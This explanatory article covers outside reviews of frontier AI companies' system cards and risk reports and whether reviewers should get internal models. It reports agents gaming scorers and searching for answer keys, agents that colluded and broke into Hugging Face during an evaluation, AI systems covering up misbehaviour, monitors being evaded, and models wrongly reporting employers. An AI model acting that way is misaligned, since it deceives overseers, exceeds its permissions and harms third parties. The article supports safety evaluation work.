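# AI help for outside evaluators, and whether AI companies should give them their best internal models

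## Who checks frontier AI models from outside, and what is being proposed?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them and do most of the testing used to decide whether to release them. A few outside organisations check that work by running their own tests, reviewing how the company did its testing, and looking for gaps in the company's written argument. In 2026 some people in the field began to argue that these outsiders cannot keep up without AI help, and that the companies should therefore let them use their best models, including those unavailable to the public.

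### System cards and risk reports

A company that releases a frontier model usually publishes a system card with it. This is a technical report by the developer's own staff on what the model can do, how they tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and which refusals, filters and monitoring they use as safeguards to limit what users can do. Cards can be long, and important facts can appear deep inside them. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) cites a disclosure in the 319-page card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the company had deliberately made Claude less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. An outsider would struggle to establish this just by trying the model out.

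A risk report is broader. In it, a developer makes its case for how large the risks from its models are, including models that only its own staff use. Developers write these reports periodically, not only when they launch a model. An unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals it, or if staff rely on it to build its successors without noticing that something is wrong with it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for instance, had a section on automated research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building AI systems.

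The decisions behind these documents follow a common two-stage pattern, described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone developing biological weapons. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. A model wrongly judged to be below the threshold never reaches the second stage. For most people outside the company, the only account of how it reached its decision is the card or risk report, which the company itself wrote. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders.

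### The outside evaluators and what they do

METR, a non-profit known as ARC Evals in 2023, tests how much models can do on their own and how far they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people in charge of it. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Transluce builds tools for inspecting models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, are government bodies that do related work. Newer bodies are joining them, such as AVERI, an auditing organisation that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

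The Frontier Model Forum concedes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Payment arrangements vary. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it model access and tokens, the units of text used to measure how much a model is used. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the result.

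The most familiar job of outside evaluators is running their own tests. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model to test with their own methods. METR measured its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half of the time. SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test, and the security firm Irregular also published an assessment. Some teams worked with versions that had fewer safeguards. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, to check whether it was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also asks individual specialists to try a model on scenarios in their field and score how much it helps, which provides expert judgement where no good benchmark exists.

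Reviewing a developer's methods is a different task, in which the reviewer checks whether the company's tests measure what its staff think they measure. A model that does well on questions about pathogens might be able to help make a weapon, or it might only know microbiology, and a badly designed test won't show which. OpenAI commissioned a review of this kind for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Because a malicious user might retrain the models to be dangerous, OpenAI's staff did such retraining themselves to see how dangerous the models could become. Over several weeks they shared their approach and results with outside assessors, including METR. They changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations they had adopted and why they had rejected the others.

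OpenAI says it chose a review here over independent tests because experiments of that size take infrastructure and expertise that few people outside the large companies have. An AI assistant might make up for some of the missing expertise, but not for the missing hardware. Assessors can sometimes go further and rerun a developer's tests, which may expose errors in the code or scores that shift with small changes in wording, but this also takes time and computing power.

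The remaining job is mostly reading cards and risk reports, in which a company argues from its staff's test results that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers check that argument for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum names some common faults, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, ignoring unfavourable results, or assuming that attackers will miss simple tricks. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's documents in this way, including a pilot report on sabotage risk and the automated-research section of the February 2026 risk report.

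Readers without any special standing can also review companies' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and checkable the reporting is, but does not test the models. As the Forum acknowledges, documents describe safeguards as the company designed them, so reading them cannot show how the safeguards hold up under attack.

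### From the first tests to the complaint of 2024

METR's list of its evaluations begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. That October, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) addressed a problem facing outside researchers in general. Companies were restricting access to their best models, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse, but outsiders needed enough access to do important safety research.

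Progress after that was slow. In 2024 a critic of the companies reviewed the public record and concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, contrary to what many people in AI safety assumed. METR's own list has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, which is consistent with this conclusion. The critic found only one recent case of a company sharing a model with an evaluator before release, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute what the critic considered minimal access. The critic also objected to treating red-teaming as a substitute for evaluation. In red-teaming, as the critic described it, several specialists each spend about ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, whereas an evaluation team uses tests that took it roughly 10,000 hours to develop.

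It is less clear why the companies held back. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. Someone who apparently had first-hand knowledge said much of the trouble was ordinary disorganisation, because Anthropic was overhauling its deployment system while METR wanted the model running, and both organisations kept changing their points of contact. If so, the obstacle in this case was less a matter of principle than the companies' public statements suggested.

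Outside testing improved somewhat during 2024. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute, and METR did an initial exploration of how well the model could act on its own. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that year, called this better than nothing but inferred that the UK testers had only the shallowest access, so ordinary users, with much more time and better techniques, might find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. From August 2024, METR's list includes many OpenAI and Anthropic models, the latest being Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR lists its first methodology review and its first review of a developer's risk report in October 2025, so its reviewing work is only about a year old.

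### Studying a model and using one

In 2023 and 2024, people argued about whether outside evaluators should be allowed to test AI companies' models. The newer proposal is to let evaluators use a model as a tool in their own work.

An internal model is one that a developer's staff can use but the public cannot. GPT-5 was an internal model while outside teams tested early versions of it. Companies also keep models they never intend to sell, such as OpenAI's "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, even a harmful one.

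A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and lets it run for many steps or in many copies. Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, for example, lets the model open files, run commands and look at the results before deciding what to do next. Without a scaffold, the model could only produce text. A better scaffold can get more work out of the same model, so a reviewer who received the model alone might be able to do less with it than the company's staff.

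Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a piece of work. If a review takes ten days unaided and five with AI help, the uplift is 2x. (This differs from "novice uplift" in biosecurity, which is how much closer a model brings an untrained person to carrying out something dangerous.) Good measurements are scarce. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, they reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Value is not quite the same as speed, and METR gives reasons to be sceptical that the effect is so large.

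Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the AI help available to a developer's staff and the help available to outsiders. Nardo expects the worst gaps where a company never releases its best model, or releases it months after staff began using it. Smaller gaps can occur where safeguards restrict the public but not the staff, where prices or usage limits keep outsiders from running a model at the same scale, or where only the company can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task).

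An evaluator may be allowed to test an unreleased model but not to use it for its own research. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release without the usual safeguards, and a commenter on Nardo's post cited this as an example of good access. The reply was that "access" could mean permission to study a model or permission to use it, and that the post was mostly about the latter. To Nardo's knowledge, organisations such as METR and UK AISI, which have good enough security to handle unreleased models, still could not use the best internal models to speed up their own research. If so, an evaluator might test an unreleased model while using a publicly available one to debug the test code. Contracts can also limit how evaluators use the models they test. Sample clauses that OpenAI has published treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential, and bar assessors from using confidential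 information for anything except their services to OpenAI.

The two kinds of access also need different technical arrangements. Another commenter on Nardo's post, who rated the two about equally important, pointed out that people who study models benefit especially from being able to fine-tune them, inspect their internal workings, or write the opening words of a model's answer and see how it continues. Someone who wants help reviewing a 300-page card mostly needs a strong model in a good scaffold, enough capacity to run it at length, and permission to show it any confidential material the review depends on.

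### The proposal

The proposal comes from a 2026 post about system cards on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. Its author expects the cards to get worse by default and wants outsiders to focus on scrutinising them, along with the risk reports that companies publish. The author argues that if cards grow more complicated and reviewers have less time to go through them properly, reviewers need AI assistance, so companies should give reviewers their best internal models and scaffolds. The author adds that companies should treat the scrutiny of system cards as a target capability, which presumably means working to make their models good at it.

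The post's author puts this recommendation in the second of two tiers, alongside talking to governments and pressing companies to share code and transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test). The more modest top tier consists of keeping a list of possible improvements to the cards, writing critical reviews, sending sections to subject experts, talking to company staff and publicising the results. A reviewer can start on all of these with the published card and a public model, though a borrowed internal model would make some of the work faster, or perhaps better.

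Nardo ranks model access much higher, as one of the top priorities for the outside safety community over the six to twelve months from July 2026, and wants it for a much wider group, including forecasters, grantmakers and academic laboratories. Even so, *Third-party model access*, a LessWrong topic page that Nardo edited that month, leaves open which organisations should get access first and what the downsides would be. The proposal for reviewers of system cards is more modest, since it could begin with the few organisations that already handle unreleased models.

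Even if outside reviewers need AI help, it does not follow that companies should share their best internal models, because models sold to the public might be enough. If the internal models are much better, lending them out still carries some risk of misuse or leaks, and the reviewer comes to depend on a tool built by the company under review.

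## Are system cards outgrowing the people who review them?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of whether reviewers are falling behind, because METR usually publishes what it received, what it asked for and how long each review took. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. They show how reviewing works at a company that invites it.

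### What a reviewer checks

The LessWrong post behind the proposal describes a critical review as checking whether each conclusion follows from its premises, whether the premises are realistic and fit the best available science, whether something else could explain the observations, and whether the experiments contain errors. METR's reviews have examples of all these checks.

An argument can fail even when every fact in it is true. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 carried very little sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model takes harmful actions of its own accord and so contributes to a later catastrophe. One reason it gave was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, and part of the evidence for this was that the model fell for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. METR's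 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rejected the inference, because a model can be easy to trick and still be good at long, complicated work.

A report's premises can also be too optimistic. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff considered whether a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could pass its aims on to other copies of itself. They were reassured that the copies could communicate only in plain text, which software and employees monitor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects that a piece of text might look harmless to a person and still change how another copy, or even the monitoring model, behaves.

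The search for other explanations has led to METR's most persistent disagreement with Anthropic. A model that behaves well in a staged test may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's staff answered that they generate many new scenarios for each run, but METR expected models to recognise these as artificial too. METR thought it could learn little from such tests without measurements of how often models recognise them and how that changes the models' behaviour.

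Errors in the experiments are the hardest to find by reading a system card. Anthropic published a worryingly high score for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments.

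### Questions and answers

METR began the first of these reviews on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team an unredacted draft. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own staff, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Another was that Anthropic had told METR about every surprising ability or technique it knew of that was relevant to the risk.

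Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of their report. The correction mattered because part of Anthropic's argument relied on reading the model's reasoning, and a model under such pressure may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

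An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points by then. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low.

The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report went faster. Anthropic sent the draft on 11 February 2026, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic received a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic's private answers settled three of METR's objections and led METR to downgrade a fourth. The fourth concerned an AI scan that looked for incentives to seek power in the environments used to train the model. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

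METR again accepted the overall conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR (2026) said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

In May 2026 METR found a section of an Anthropic risk report inadequate. In that section, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Tests would normally support such a claim, but most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning the model did too well on them for them to show what it couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

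METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere below 50%, and asking more people the same question would not have narrowed that range.

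At first, three employees said such a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic's staff went back to only these five, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review, because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a no.

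The five initial answers are in the Opus 4.6 system card, so a reader could have caught part of the problem by comparing two public documents. Software that compares long documents might well help with that. But METR learned about the missing answer only through correspondence with Anthropic.

METR had other complaints about the wording. The survey's title and opening line stated that it would help decide whether the model belonged in ASL-4, a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules. The key question also sat in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could nudge people towards reassuring answers. It had no reason to believe the follow-up messages had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them. After its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge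 how AI affects their work.

The reasoning also had two gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it assumed automation would show up in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. The more serious gap was that Anthropic had addressed only full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

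METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a relevant field. An internal model has no record of public use, so reviewers would have to rely on the developer's evidence and whatever tests they could run themselves.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

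Ruling out dangerous automation has become harder since then. A cybersecurity blogger's summary of the next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that the company has also admitted that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to say confidently that its models have not crossed its thresholds for AI research.

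One of those thresholds is an early warning, which Anthropic would reach when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor all of its AI development. The August report put the speedup at less than a factor of two, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR then spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

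METR had much deeper access this time than for the earlier reviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages that mention scores for unreleased models, training records, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

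These figures make it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but the range extends well above and below it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the investigation as her colleagues' work, said that on her reading the company had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. She adds that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it is over the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

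The November result also supports one of METR's objections from May, when it faulted Anthropic for leaving out the possibility that research could speed up dramatically before AI could do all of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from people working with AI, and less from fully autonomous work.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the estimate. He argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he reads the test scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but outsiders can't use it to settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most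 informative.

### Testing the argument from complexity

The LessWrong post gives four reasons to expect that reviewing will get harder:

1. Cards and risk reports will become more complicated.
2. Reviewers will have less time to go through them.
3. More of the evidence will be private.
4. Companies will have stronger incentives to mislead.

It bases the request for AI help on the first two. The other two matter here because a reviewer might be unable to overcome them even with excellent AI help.

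System cards have grown longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 ran to about 60 pages in 2023, and Anthropic's joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 in 2025. The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report adds another 186. The comparison is rough because it mixes two companies and the later cards each cover two models, but those differences are too small to explain a fivefold increase in about three years.

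Still, page count is a poor measure of the work of reviewing. At three minutes a page, a person could read 319 pages in about 16 hours, or two working days. METR's reviews took weeks because the reviewers had to check what they read and ask about what was missing.

The structure of Anthropic's sabotage argument hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports, going from nine routes to catastrophe and three general claims to eight routes and four claims. The argument is laborious to check because its parts depend on each other. In 2026, for instance, METR's doubts about the alignment tests weakened the case on three of the eight routes, and a reviewer who took the routes one at a time might miss that. The post's author expects companies to run more of their tests on versions of a model that predate the released one. Reviewers would then also have to judge whether the results carry over.

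In the post, "less time" means a shorter gap between a card's publication and the point when a catastrophe might occur. This is a forecast that past reviews can't confirm, though they do show how long METR has needed so far.

| What METR examined | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 26 October 2025 | 67 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 21 |
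| Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 52 |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | Mid-August 2026 | Late October 2026 | About 77 |

(The end date is when METR sent its text for publication review, except in 2025, when it is the date of the last draft METR assessed.)

These figures show no sign that METR has had less and less time for its reviews. But METR was also not working to a release date. The models in the first three rows were already in public use, so a slow review did not delay anything, but it also did not inform the decision to release them.

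By the time a slow review is finished, the company may already have a newer model. Before METR finished its 2025 review, Anthropic had published a card for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The May 2026 review includes a note that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than the model under discussion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives completion dates of July, August to September, and September to October 2026 for three unreleased models that METR identified. At least one of them, and probably two, finished training while METR was still investigating.

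If METR's estimate is right, this gets worse even when reviews take no longer. If models improve twice as fast as they did before, a ten-week review spans as much change as a twenty-week review used to. This seems to be the strongest evidence for the post's second premise, although it comes from one company and from tasks that are easy to score.

More reviewers would help too. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was "investing heavily in hiring", and that August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. The 2025 review began with a small team, and METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring software in March 2026 took one employee three weeks. Money cannot quickly produce experienced reviewers, but some of the apparent need for faster readers may be a need for more readers, especially as METR's list has no comparable review of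 another company's risk report.

The author expects companies to have more secrets as AI speeds up their research, and to guard them more closely from competitors and thieves. In the 2025 sabotage report, the redactions were small and METR thought they were reasonable. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, which did not much affect METR's conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where noted. In November, METR could no longer give a similar assurance about its work on Anthropic.

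This fits the premise, but the November investigation was unusual because METR was asking how Anthropic makes progress, which is highly sensitive commercially. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but he defended them by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. So METR saw more than ever before, while the public saw a smaller share of what mattered. An AI reading tool might have helped METR if Anthropic had let the tool process the confidential files, but it would not have helped readers of the public version.

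The post's author worries most about companies' incentives to mislead. As the risks rise, a company that wants to call them low has to distort the truth more. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so a company will have more to lose by being candid. The author doesn't assume that everyone involved would be lying, since most employees might sincerely believe, on flimsy evidence, that their models are safe.

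The staff survey looks like a mild case of that. Its title, the wording of its main table, the follow-up with only those respondents whose answers were worrying, and the miscounted answer all pushed towards a finding of low risk. METR did not accuse anyone of deceit. The SHADE-Arena error made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic's mistakes have not all been in its favour.

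Anthropic's conduct since then gives both sides some support. It had the right to veto METR's reviews in March and May 2026 but reported no veto or cuts to their conclusions, and the May review was published without redactions. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long outside reading of the August document, complains that Anthropic's staff at several points in effect concede an objection without changing their conclusions. We can infer little from this about companies that do not invite reviewers, where the incentive to mislead would be harder to see.

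### Would better documents do more than faster readers?

A longer document is not necessarily worse. METR has mostly asked Anthropic to add things: finer-grained survey answers, a description of how long respondents had used the model, measurements of evaluation awareness, and reasons for claims that staff had only asserted. The statement that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold was short and easy to read but wrong, and an accurate version would have taken another sentence or two. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

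The companies' own AI systems could also improve the evidence. The post points out that these systems could repeat more experiments, read more transcripts, and run more ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to see what difference it makes. If the systems did this well, reviewers might receive a longer card with fewer mistakes, but would also have to check the AI's work. The scan of Opus 4.6's training environments is an early example. METR wanted the scanning model's instructions changed, and advised Anthropic to use several different models for such jobs and have people verify their judgements.

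The author suggests that the quality of system cards may fall and then recover as AI improves. While AI is obviously bad at writing them, staff do the work themselves. When AI becomes passable, its drafts and analyses look good enough for busy staff to accept, but contain errors that staff would not have made, or would have caught in their own work. Once AI is good at the work, staff can safely hand it over.

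Nobody has measured this effect, and it depends on staff overestimating their AI. If they knew its work was only passable, they could check it more carefully. METR has questioned how well people judge AI's effect on their own work, which makes such a mistake plausible but is not evidence that cards have got worse. Reviewers could make the same mistake. If they relied on a barely adequate model, they might write a fluent critique that missed the important flaw, and this would be most likely when cards were at their worst.

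Clearer writing could remove some of the difficulty. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. In 2026 it asked for testable statements about which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and for some indication of how much misbehaviour would count against Anthropic's conclusion. A card with this information could still be 300 pages long, but reviewers would know where to spend their time. This information would also help people outside METR, including those with no access to an internal model.

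Faster reading does least where the evidence is missing from the document. METR discovered the problem with the chain-of-thought training because it asked a question and Anthropic's staff investigated. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models, even after receiving an explanation of the method. And according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it took a researcher working inside Anthropic to show that a person could disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort. (The researcher also found that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered his or her notes.)

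The dates in the May 2026 review give a rough idea of how much time AI help could save. METR received the additional material on 6 March and sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements 19 days later. It took another 20 days to share a draft review, 13 to send the final versions, and 11 to publish. If AI had halved the time needed to produce the list of disagreements, and nothing else had changed, the review would have come out nine or ten days earlier, after about 53 days instead of 63. Halving the drafting time as well would have cut the total to about 43 days. The savings would be smaller if METR spent some of those weeks waiting for Anthropic to reply, as it probably did.

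## Which parts of a reviewer's work can AI do?

AI can shorten some of a reviewer's tasks but not others, because it saves time only when checking its output is faster than doing the work by hand. Many of the published measurements date from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do, but they show which kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Reading transcripts

An agent may work for hours on a single test task, and an evaluation can include thousands of such runs. The scores can be misleading, since an agent might fail because its web browser is broken or succeed by finding the answer key. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out what happened.

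Docent, made by Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with UK AISI's testing software, use a language model to do the first reading of transcripts. The reviewer writes a question in ordinary English, such as whether the agent looked for the answers instead of solving the problem. The model reads each transcript, gives a verdict and cites the passages that support it. The reviewer can then confirm in minutes a passage that might take days to find unaided. Docent can also sort its findings into groups, which helps a reviewer who doesn't yet know what to look for. With Scout, the reviewer can compare the model's verdicts with people's labels for a sample of transcripts.

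In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. The runs produced about 2.5 billion tokens of text, which would take a person roughly sixty years to read full-time. With a model's help, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, instead of solving the task. Other agents had misused credit cards while booking flights. A person can verify each of these discoveries, but can't tell from them how many other incidents the model missed.

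That missing number is the model's recall, the share of real problems it finds. A reviewer also needs to know the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Low precision wastes the reviewer's time, but low recall is more dangerous because the reviewer may not notice it.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation, and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A person can check a suspected case of cheating directly, but the conclusion about underperformance is harder to verify because it relies on the reviewing model not having missed anything. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the monitoring results weren't misleading.

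Evaluators can measure a reading model's recall by planting something for it to find. In work that METR described in February 2026, agents carried out a side task alongside their main one while another model reviewed their actions and tried to spot the side task. The reviewing model's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. This supports the view that a reviewer studying a very capable model needs a capable assistant, though not necessarily an unreleased one.

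Even when a model finds all the suspicious passages, people still have to decide how to treat them. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected cheating and how it treated the cases it found. If an agent alters the scoring program instead of completing the task, METR could count the run as a failure, leave it out, or take it as evidence of a different ability, and each choice gives a different result.

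The largest reading task of this kind so far arose from a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

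Reading all of that at one minute per item would take nearly 1,170 hours, and a minute is very little time for a file of code. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. Five people reading full-time from the day of the discovery would not quite have finished by then. An investigation on this scale has to use sampling or machine reading.

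A model is well suited to some parts of such an inquiry, such as counting the agents that took part or sorting their messages by subject, and a person can check a sample of the results. Explaining the attack is harder, because an investigator has to compare explanations that may fit many of the same messages. METR, for example, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A model that reads each message separately could also miss a plan that several agents put together over many messages.

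Reading also depends on the record being complete, because if an agent can keep something out of its transcript, a better reader of transcripts won't find it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities.

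Conversations with real users also raise a privacy problem. In August 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which Claude answered outsiders' questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. A person would need about four working years to read that many at two minutes each. Through an arrangement like this, outsiders can learn how people use a model without seeing anyone's private messages.

Using AI to flag conversations works better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. Suppose 50 of 250,000 conversations involve some dangerous use, and a model recognises 45 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2,545 conversations, of which fewer than 2% are dangerous. An investigator who could open the flagged conversations would soon discover this, but an outsider who received only the total would think the problem was about fifty times as common as it was.

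Outsiders could guard against this by first testing the model on conversations whose contents they already know. They could also ask the company to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations and report how many were flagged correctly. Without such a check, they would have to trust the figures from the company's own model.

### Probing a model's behaviour

Transcripts show only how a model behaved in situations that someone already set up. To look for new problems, a tester has to invent a situation, play the user, make up the results of the model's actions and score the outcome. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other models to do most of this work.

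The tester describes a scenario in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents tools for the target model and writes the tools' output. If a conversation isn't productive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour, so a person can read the worst ones first.

Fronsdal, Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. In some scenarios, models tried to report their employer for acts that were clearly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models seem to have been responding partly to the scenario's resemblance to a familiar whistleblower story. A human tester might never have thought to try a harmless version, and trying one by machine takes little effort.

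A collection of strange behaviours doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many more there are to find. Researchers get round this by deliberately training a fault into a model and sending an agent to look for it. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, built three agents and gave each a different job:

| The agent's job | Result |
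|---|---|
| Work out the hidden goal of an altered model | 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined many attempts |
| Try many scenarios and report odd behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Write a test for a behaviour that someone has described | 88% of tests could tell the altered model from a normal one |

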